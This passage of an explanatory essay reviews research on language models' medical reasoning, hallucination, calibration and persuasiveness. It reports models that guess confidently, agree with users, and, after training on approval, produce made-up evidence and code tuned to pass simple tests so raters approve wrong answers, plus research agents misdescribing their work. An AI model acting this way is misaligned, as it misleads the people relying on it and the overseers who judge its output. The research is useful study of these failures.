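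The strongest reply is that models are improving fast. Kirgis and colleagues used Opus 4.8. In *Into the Unknown*, that model never passed on integrity, while Opus 5.5 passed four times and GPT-6 Astra 11 times. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents' success rate on the company's own research tasks rose between March and October, from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. These are a company's estimates for short tasks, and success ranged from 25% for one kind of programming to 79% for monitoring training runs. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, based on early access to a model newer than any in these tests, reports that the model's remaining weaknesses are no longer simple errors or invented facts and are harder to describe.

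*Into the Unknown* shows a similar pattern. GPT-5.6 Sol's papers failed 11.3% of the integrity criteria, while GPT-6 Astra's failed 2.2%. On the scientists' other criteria, the failure rate fell only from 25% to 16%. OpenAI's newer model has largely stopped misdescribing its work, but it has made less progress toward doing what the scientists asked for.

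## Medical reasoning

Medicine is a good field for testing whether language models that give right answers also reason soundly. A biopsy, a blood test or the later course of an illness often shows whether a diagnosis was right. Medical schools also test how students weigh evidence, separately from whether they name the right disease.

### Diagnosis by asking questions and ordering tests

In October 2026, *Science* published a Microsoft study of MAI-DxO, software in which one language model plays a panel of five doctors. Microsoft AI announced it in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). MAI-DxO and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests before naming the disease. The physicians worked alone but could consult reference materials. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*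 gives the results.

| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| 304 very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine | 83.2% | 36.1% |
| 325 emergency patients who went on to a hospital ward | 80.3% | 46.8% |

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) had described the method a year earlier, using older models. A case starts with two or three sentences, for instance that a 29-year-old woman is in hospital with a sore throat and bleeding around the tonsils, and that antibiotics haven't helped. The physician or the system can then ask questions, order specific tests or commit to a final diagnosis. A second language model, the gatekeeper, has the full case file and reveals a finding only when asked. A third model grades the final diagnosis against the published one on a five-point scale. A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct, because treatment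 would stay largely the same. Microsoft's own physicians regraded 112 diagnoses and disagreed with the model's grade on only five.

On the panel, one "doctor" keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases and another picks the tests that best distinguish them. A third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, a fourth looks for cheaper tests, and a fifth checks the others for consistency. DoNews' *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026) describes a patient who had been falling for months and had weak legs, bruises, bleeding gums and missing teeth. Without the panel, GPT-5 focused on nerve problems, ordered one test after another and ended with a vague explanation involving several factors. The panel took into account that the patient had had a gastric bypass, an operation that reroutes the gut, and rarely ate fruit. It proposed scurvy, and a vitamin C test confirmed it.

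Most of the accuracy comes from the underlying model. On the hard cases, GPT-5 with a short prompt got 78.9% right, according to UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation*. The panel added only about four points, though it also cut the estimated cost of tests from $8,400 to about $5,400 a case. The panel helped the newer GPT-5.5 much more, raising its score from 72% to almost 87%, as Punto Informatico's *Microsoft sviluppa una Superintelligenza medica* reports. On the emergency cases, GPT-5.5 scored about 85% with or without the panel.

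The panel consists of five copies of the same model, so it has no more medical knowledge than the model alone. GPT-5.5's 15 extra points must come from using that knowledge differently or from more computation. Nori and colleagues read cases in which the panel and OpenAI's o3 alone had disagreed, and found that o3 seemed to fix on its first impression, while the panel often looked for contrary evidence and changed course. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. o3 suspected an antibiotic, ordered tests including a brain scan, and got the diagnosis wrong at a cost of $3,431. The panel first asked the patient about hand sanitiser and got the diagnosis right for $795.

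### What the simulation leaves out

Specialists or whole teams would normally handle cases as hard as these 304, but the study compared MAI-DxO with neither. The physicians also could not look anything up in the 2025 version, where they averaged 20%.

None of the patients in the hard cases was healthy, so Nori and colleagues couldn't measure false alarms. Suppose 10 in every 1,000 tired patients have a rare disease, and a system recognises 83% of those cases but also wrongly diagnoses the disease in 5% of the other patients. It will name the disease in about 58 patients, only about 8 of whom have it. A test that includes only sick people can't measure that 5% error rate, and most of the patients a family doctor sees don't have such a disease.

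The emergency cases are closer to ordinary practice, but Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* points out that they include only patients with an identifiable complaint and a final diagnosis. Clinicians reviewed 71 of the records and corrected the reference diagnosis in 13. If the unreviewed records have the same error rate, about 18% of their reference diagnoses are wrong, and even a perfect diagnostician would lose credit on those cases. The rate would be lower if the reviewers chose doubtful records, but a model that scores about 85%, as GPT-5.5 did, may still have little room to improve on this test.

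Memorization could also have helped, since the 304 cases were published between 2017 and 2025. Nori and colleagues held out the 56 most recent cases, and the results on these were just as good, though the older models could not have seen most of them in training. This check is weaker for GPT-5.5, which came out in April 2026. But GPT-5.5 did worse alone than GPT-5, which would be unlikely if it were mainly reproducing published answers.

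All the exchanges were in writing, and someone had already examined the patient and recorded the relevant findings. Lapid reports in *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* that Microsoft will next test the system on patients in the emergency waiting rooms of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

### Removing the right option

Other researchers have slightly changed familiar medical questions to test whether models rely on shortcuts, as researchers did with puzzles. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 100 questions from MedQA, a standard multiple-choice test, and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician checked the altered questions, and the team kept the 68 for which the new option was correct. In one, the original answer was "Reassurance".

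| Model | Original questions | Altered questions | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93% | 84% | 9 |
| o3-mini | 96% | 79% | 16 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o | 85% to 93% | 49% to 62% | 26 to 37 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81% | 43% | 38 |

The paper's text and table disagree about which of the three models in the third row fell by 26, 34 and 37 points.

A model that works out that the patient only needs reassurance will detect that this option is missing, while one that picks the option that best matches the description will choose an unnecessary treatment. Bedi and colleagues conclude that the models rely on familiar patterns more than their exam scores suggest. But they didn't test people on the altered questions, and students also learn to pick the best available option even when none seems right. Ambiguous questions can't explain most of the fall in scores,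 because DeepSeek-R1 answered only 6 fewer of the 68 questions correctly.

The two reasoning models held up best, so writing out steps seems to help a model settle on an answer before it looks for a match. All six models are now old. The weakness they showed matters in practice because a referral letter often suggests two or three possible diagnoses, and the right one may not be among them.

### How far one fact should move a diagnosis

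In script concordance tests, which medical educators devised for trainees, the test-taker judges how much a new piece of information should change a doctor's mind. For example, a 60-year-old woman is suddenly short of breath, and the doctor is considering a blood clot in the lung. The doctor then learns that she took a long flight two days ago. The test-taker rates the change from −2 (a clot is now much less likely) to +2 (much more likely), with 0 for no change.

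Such questions have no single right answer, so the score depends on a panel of experienced doctors:

credit = panel members who gave the same rating ÷ panel members who gave the most popular rating.

Suppose six of ten panel members choose +1, three choose +2 and one chooses 0. An answer of +1 then earns a full point, +2 earns half a point, 0 earns a sixth of a point, and a negative rating earns nothing.

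If the chance of a clot was 20%, the odds were 1 to 4. If recent long flights are twice as common among patients with a clot as among similar patients without one, the odds become 2 to 4, or a 33% chance. So +1 is reasonable here, because the doctor should take the possibility of a clot more seriously but still consider a heart attack or pneumonia.

In a 2025 NEJM AI study, summarised in PCMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, McCoy and colleagues gave language models 750 such questions from ten international collections. The models overused the extreme ratings. They often did worse than senior residents (doctors near the end of specialist training), which AusDoc's *AI can't beat doctors at this clinical reasoning test* attributes to overconfidence. McCoy told ICT&Health that models overrate trivial details and fail to change their conclusions when the patient's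 information changes. The preprint, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, reports that the reasoning model o1-preview did worse than the older GPT-4o. Writing out steps helped with Bedi's altered questions, but it evidently didn't stop o1-preview from overusing the extreme ratings.

The scoring counts the panel's opinion as correct, so a model loses credit if it is right and the panel is wrong. It also rewards caution wherever the panel is cautious. A model might estimate the probabilities sensibly and still choose "much more likely" too often. Asking for the probability before and after the new fact would show whether a model misjudges the evidence or misuses the scale.

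### Broader and newer tests

*Can LLMs Reason Like Doctors?* (Merenda, Gomez-Perez and Rigau, 2026) tested 77 models, from very small ones to the leading systems, on three sets of medical questions covering the reasoning process, resistance to cognitive biases, and metacognition. Most models struggled, even after special medical training. The larger ones did better but still had clear limitations.

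Another 2026 study tested 21 models on 29 standard cases, revealing each case in stages. Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* reports that the models were getting better at the final diagnosis when they had full information, but did poorly at the differential diagnosis, the list of diseases that could explain the symptoms so far. One of the researchers told Medical Economics that doctors need this list to decide what information to collect. The models date from 2025 or earlier. According to epocrates, reasoning models improved only incrementally on their predecessors.

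Nobody seems to have repeated Bedi's or McCoy's test on models from 2026, although better material now exists. For the dataset *ER-REASON*, two emergency physicians wrote script concordance questions from 194 real patient visits, but the usual scoring can't capture how much doctors differ with only two experts. *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Prem, Kuppa and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for which researchers can generate new questions, which makes memorised answers less useful.

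### Findings for tests that nobody did

If a physician or the system orders a test that the published case doesn't mention, Microsoft's gatekeeper invents a realistic result that fits the rest of the file. It originally answered "Not Available", but this revealed that the request was misguided. Physicians reviewed 508 of its responses, some real and some invented, and flagged only eight as possibly inappropriate. A small model from 2025 could therefore invent test results that doctors accepted.

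The gatekeeper was instructed to invent findings. A model that does so unasked is dangerous, for instance if a chest X-ray fails to upload but the model describes a shadow on the lung anyway. Suppose the patient's fever and cough alone make the probability of pneumonia 50%, and such a shadow is five times as common with pneumonia as without it. A real shadow would raise the probability to 83%, and the doctor who reads the report will act on that figure, even though an invented shadow leaves the probability at 50%. If the model diagnoses pneumonia, it will be right half the time, and anyone who marks only the diagnosis will then give it full credit.

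High scores on questions with images don't rule out this kind of guessing, because a question's text can reveal much of what its image shows. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* reports that on Japan's national medical exam, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 96.1% of the questions with images right and 97.6% of the others. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok-4 did significantly worse on the questions with images, so the text was probably not enough for them. Researchers can test this directly by asking the same questions without the images. A model should then say that the image is missing, and any findings it describes must come from the text or from patterns it learned in training.

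### What high accuracy proves

The models' age explains part of the conflict between these results. Microsoft's best scores come from GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, while Bedi's models date from early 2025 or before. But age can't explain all of it, because o1-preview did well on one kind of test and badly on the other. It outperformed physicians on several diagnostic tasks in a 2026 study in Science by Brodeur and colleagues. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that in emergency cases it gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis 67% of the time, compared with 55% for physicians. However, o1-preview did worse than GPT-4o at judging how far a new fact should shift a diagnosis.

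One explanation is that the two tests require different skills. Someone can recognise a disease from the whole pattern of symptoms without being able to say how much each symptom contributes, as experienced doctors do. Brodeur's results fit this explanation. On 143 published cases, o1-preview included the right diagnosis in its list of possibilities 78.3% of the time but ranked it first only 52% of the time, according to epocrates. In about a quarter of the cases, the model listed the right disease but ranked another one higher.

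allenlimd, in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, objects that five of the study's six experiments compared the model with doctors who had worked on different cases, with different graders. In the emergency experiment, where both had the same patients, the model's lead was clear on arrival but no longer statistically significant once the full workup was available. The model therefore seems to help most when information is scarce. This is surprising next to the Mass General Brigham result, but the two studies measured different things. A list can contain the right disease and still omit a dangerous one that the doctor needs to rule out.

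A system can't get 83% of such cases right by luck when the answer could be any of thousands of diseases, so it must have used the findings. In Microsoft's test, it also had to decide which findings to ask for. Choosing a vitamin C test for a patient with weak legs is better evidence of reasoning than a written explanation, because a model can make up the explanation afterwards. Sim and Chen (2025), in *Critique of impure reason*, note that surprisingly few studies look at how medical models reason, as opposed to how often they are right. Such studies could start with records of which tests a system ordered and what it did when a result contradicted its leading diagnosis.

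### A right diagnosis for a wrong reason

Sometimes a model's reason for suspecting a diagnosis makes no difference to the patient. If a model correctly suspects a broken wrist because of an irrelevant word in the notes, the X-ray will still show the fracture, and the treatment will be the same.

A model's reason for a diagnosis matters when treatment depends on the cause of the disease as well as its name. Suppose a model correctly diagnosed scurvy in the patient with the gastric bypass, but only because the patient ate little fruit. It might recommend oranges and vitamin C tablets, and the gums would probably heal. But a gastric bypass can also cause shortages of iron, vitamin B12 and other nutrients, and a lack of B12 can permanently damage the nerves. A doctor who followed the model's reasoning might never test for B12 deficiency. Microsoft's scoring would have given this answer full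 marks, since it compares the diagnosis with the published one and doesn't assess the reasoning.

A wrong reason can also mislead a doctor later, when new results arrive. If a model diagnoses pneumonia from a shadow that isn't on the scan and the patient doesn't improve on antibiotics, the doctor may suspect a resistant infection, because the scan seemed to confirm the diagnosis. Without the false finding, the doctor would have considered a blood clot sooner.

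In other cases the harm falls on someone else. Doctors at one hospital might order a particular scan only when they already suspect cancer. A model could learn that patients there who get the scan usually have cancer, and it would be right about most of them. At a hospital that scans everyone with a cough, getting the scan would be very weak evidence of cancer, and the model's predictions would frighten many healthy people.

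## Why wrong analysis sounds confident and persuades readers

Models' answers often sound just as confident when they are wrong, so readers can't rely on tone to spot a wrong diagnosis. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy", and Claude named an investment fund whose initials don't match. None of the answers included the Production Guild of Great Britain, an admission of not knowing, or a question about where the user had seen the letters. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations.

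### Why guessing pays

An earlier version of the work, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), explains where the guesses come from. In the first stage of training, a network learns to predict text, but no pattern in the text predicts a stranger's birthday. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, the theory predicts that the network will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. Facts that appear only once indicate how many are missing, just as a birdwatcher who has seen many species only once has probably missed many others. Country capitals appear often, and models rarely get them wrong.

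A network can be well calibrated and still state falsehoods without qualification. If it hasn't learned a person's birthday, it may correctly give each of the 365 dates about the same small probability. But to write a sentence it has to pick one, so it writes "born on 7 March", just as someone who knew the date would. The reader doesn't see the probabilities that show the uncertainty.

Later training could teach the model to write "I don't know" instead, but the usual way of grading models discourages this. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A guess that is right with probability p therefore earns p on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing, so even a guess with a 1 in 365 chance is worth making. Kalai and colleagues propose a penalty for errors, which makes the average score for answering

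p − (1 − p) × penalty.

If the penalty is t/(1 − t), this is above zero only when p is greater than t. To discourage answers that are less than 75% likely to be right, the penalty should be 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 version misprints this as 2, which would set the threshold at two-thirds.)

| Chance that the answer is right | Average score, right-or-wrong grading | Average score, penalty of 3 |
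|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.40 | −1.40 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 |

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, scores replies out of 10, and under its instructions "I don't know" could score lower than an answer with factual errors.

Two small OpenAI models show the effect on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

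| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to make its best guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

On a leaderboard that counts only right answers, o4-mini beats GPT-5-mini, although it gives nearly four times as many wrong ones. When Kalai and colleagues told both models the scoring rule, GPT-5-mini also guessed instead of holding back, and scored slightly higher than o4-mini. The same model can therefore present a guess as an answer or hold back, depending on what it is told about scoring.

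This account convincingly explains why models answer when they should decline, but it explains their confident tone less well. A marker checking for the right date may well accept "probably 7 March", so a model loses nothing by hedging. Companies can also reward their models differently from how public tests score them, and GPT-5-mini's readiness to decline suggests that OpenAI did. Models probably sound certain more because of the text they learn from and the people who rate their replies.

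### Training on approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when a model learns from ratings, a method usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The study used two small models, now long obsolete. One read a story of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs. Thirty-five experienced readers judged the story answers, with three minutes per question and the passage in front of them. Ten computing and engineering students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each, and could run their own tests.

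Asking people throughout the training would have cost too much, so the researchers used automatic stand-ins. For the stories, one imitated earlier human judgements of similar arguments and another the general preferences of chatbot users. For the programs, the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests, because the students had tended to write only two or three simple ones.

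| Task and training signal | Rise in people's approval, in points | Wrong answers approved before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The answers barely became more accurate. After the training, people approved more than half of the wrong answers about the stories, which is worse than chance. They weren't being lazy, since the students spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests.

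The trained models' arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and their made-up evidence was more convincing. One reader accepted a wrong answer because it cited made-up statistics about the economic benefits of free access to research. The wrong programs became harder to read, with fewer separate parts, so the students relied more on tests that those programs could pass.

Later work has weakened these results considerably. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found that the code cut the stories off after a few hundred tokens during training. In 86% to 88% of cases, the remaining text wasn't enough to answer the question. The software that gave the rewards never received the story, so it couldn't identify a right answer. Since the model usually couldn't find one either, there was little to reward except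 a persuasive argument.

Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the three experiments with full stories, a newer model and written reasoning. Training then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy. But the conflict between reward and accuracy also disappeared when they gave the newer model the shortened stories, so the missing text can't be the only reason for the difference. They didn't repeat the part with human readers or either of the other two experiments. In the LessWrong version of their critique, they add that they would be somewhat surprised if such faults explained most of the effect on the programs. Wen's team replies there that it deliberately withheld the story from the judge because people with little time can't check every answer against a long document.

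That reply is reasonable as a description of many raters, though Wen's paper presented the set-up as ordinary training and didn't mention the missing stories. It still leaves a narrower claim, that training on approval can teach accuracy when the judge has the information needed to check an answer, and persuasion when that information is missing. The danger should be greatest for judgements about which research is worth doing, like those in *TASTE*, because a company can easily give a judge a whole story but not the result of an experiment that nobody has run.

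Raters also reward agreement. *A practical risk framework for large language model use* warns that training on human feedback makes models inclined to agree with users, and that this is especially dangerous when researchers describe their own interpretation and ask for criticism. The model may fluently restate what they already believe instead of criticizing it.

### Models that play a beginner

People who are unsure usually hesitate, leave sentences unfinished and backtrack. Borchers, Vie and Azevedo (2026), in *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud*, looked for these signs in GPT-4.1, a 2025 OpenAI model, by asking it to think like a beginner. They had recordings of ten students talking through chemistry problems on a computer tutor, 630 remarks in all. The model had to produce a student's next remark from what the student had just said.

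After one student said only "Two atoms", the model continued with "Alright, let me try to lay this out step by step" and worked through the whole problem. It did much the same after a student said "Let's get the second hint". The model's remarks followed from what came before far more closely than the students' did, and the gap doubled when the researchers also gave it the problem and the tutor's feedback.

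The model also had to predict whether the student would get the next step right. Students succeeded on about 36% of steps. GPT-4.1 estimated their chance of success at 69% on average, and at 83% when it had the extra information. It could hardly tell which steps students would get right. So "confident" in the paper's subtitle means confident about the students, and the study didn't measure how sure the model was of its own chemistry. When Borchers and colleagues asked for a plain yes or no instead, the model predicted success on only 42% of steps with the shorter prompt.

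The instructions to GPT-4.1 were deliberately minimal, and a prompt that described how beginners talk might have made it sound more like one. But most readers see the model's default style. When a person explains something smoothly, that is some evidence that they have mastered the subject, because beginners find it hard to do. GPT-4.1 explained things smoothly even when told to be a beginner, so a smooth explanation from it isn't much evidence of mastery.

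### Error rates and stated confidence

Newer models make fewer errors, though it is hard to say how many fewer. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 4.2% on the company's internal hallucination test, against 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI first announced these figures, changed them to 2% and 9.4% within hours, and restored the originals by the following evening. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact model version and set-up, a variation about as large as the 4.2% rate itself.

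Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, complained to Forlini that OpenAI's technical document barely describes the test and doesn't give the number of questions. Without that number, readers can't judge whether the difference between 4.2% and 2% is meaningful. With 200 questions, it would be about eight errors against four, which could easily be luck. With 5,000 questions, it would be 210 against 100, a difference that luck could not easily explain.

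A low error rate also makes errors harder to anticipate. If 4.2% of the answers to a person's own questions were wrong, and they carefully checked ten, they would have a 65% chance of finding no errors. Having found none, they would naturally stop checking.

It would help that person if the model were less sure of its wrong answers. In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They told the models that "I don't know" would earn three-quarters of a point, which creates the same incentive as a 3-point penalty for a wrong answer. All four would have scored higher by saying "I don't know" every time. In all cases but one, the models held back more as the stakes rose, but not nearly enough. Newer models have since replaced all four, and nobody seems to have published the same test on those.

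Asking a model how sure it is doesn't reliably show whether its answer is right. In *Evaluation of multiple generative large language models on neurology board-style questions*, ChatGPT-5 scored 78.8% after an adjustment for guessing, but its stated confidence had no significant correlation with whether its answers were right (−0.09). Gemini 2.5's correlation was −0.07. In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, older models explaining scan reports to patients also expressed high confidence in 88% of their most serious errors, ranging from 62% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 100% for Grok.

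A model can produce results like these and still be well calibrated on average. If it is right 80% of the time and gives 80% confidence for every answer, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a reader pick out the wrong answers. For that, the confidence also has to differ between right and wrong answers.

People aren't obviously better than models at judging their own accuracy. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* compared people and older models on trivia questions. Most of the models were overconfident, but the two Claude models' estimates of their overall performance were more accurate than people's. On individual questions, people's confidence was so loosely related to their accuracy that it looked random. Three of the models did better, though not especially well. A model's misplaced confidence is therefore weak evidence that it lacks understanding. It is still a practical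 problem, because a model answers far more people than any one overconfident expert does.

### Why readers believe it

In 2025 Mark Steyvers and colleagues studied how people judge models' answers from the accompanying explanations. People overestimated how accurate the answers were. They also trusted answers more when the explanations were longer, even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate.

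Readers tend to treat long, detailed writing as a sign of knowledge, a sensible habit carried over from dealing with people. Writing three detailed paragraphs about a contract takes a person time and some knowledge of contracts. A model can write three paragraphs as easily as one, whether or not it has read the contract correctly. A written chain of thought is also weak evidence that the model understood the contract, since it may not be how the model reached its answer.

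Expertise probably helps most when it comes with a way to check. Wen's students knew the programming language well, and some had taken part in programming competitions, but they still approved almost half of the wrong programs after the training. The rate for the stories was higher, at 65% to 70%, although the tasks are too different for a fair comparison between experts and ordinary readers. In Levy's experiment with school arithmetic, people with a technical background were no better at telling which steps a model's reasoning depended on. Doctors who reviewed the simulated patient records in Microsoft's study flagged very few of the findings as inappropriate, though many were invented. The model was supposed to invent findings in that study, but the result shows that a false finding can look ordinary to a specialist.

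### What helps

A probability helps a reader only if it is based on something more reliable than the model's habitual tone. Steyvers and colleagues found that people judged answers more accurately when the wording of the explanation reflected the model's internal probabilities. Most users can't see those probabilities, but they can ask the same question twice in separate conversations and compare the answers. Kalai and colleagues automated this on SimpleQA, replacing the answer with "I don't know" whenever the model judged its own two answers inconsistent. The error rates below are calculated from their published scores.

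| | Right, one answer | Wrong, one answer | Right, after comparing two | Wrong, after comparing two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

Per 100 questions, GPT-5 lost 7 right answers and avoided 30 wrong ones, which is a very good trade for anyone who would act on the answer. But comparing two answers can't catch a mistake that the model makes both times, and Claude Opus 4.5 evidently made many of those. A wrong reading of a contract could well be this kind of mistake, because the model starts from the same misleading clause both times.

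Telling the model how errors will be penalized also helps. With this in the instructions, GPT-5's average score with a penalty of 1 rose from 0.05 to 0.18, and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. Gemini 3 Pro's hardly changed. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out that hallucinations aren't inevitable, because a model can always decline to answer.

A claim that readers can check is more useful than any statement of confidence, but only if they check it in a suitable way. The made-up statistics about free access to research came with apparent quotations from the passage, and a search of the passage would have shown that they were fake. A search won't catch a genuine quotation taken out of context, or a real number attached to the wrong result, as in many of the papers by research agents. The students checked the programs with a few simple tests, but the model had learned in training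 to pass simple tests. The full set averaged 34 tests per problem. Someone checking a model's work should therefore try unusual cases first, such as an empty list, a very large number or a patient with two diseases.

When there is nothing to look up, the best option is to change the case. A reader can alter a fact that ought to reverse the conclusion and see whether it does, or leave out their own opinion and see whether the model still reaches it. In tests of this kind, models chose an unnecessary treatment after Bedi's team removed the right option, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's working led to whatever answer the user had suggested. But the researchers already knew the right answer to every version. A patient who changes one symptom and gets a different diagnosis learns that the symptom affects the model's answer, but may still need a doctor to say whether it should.
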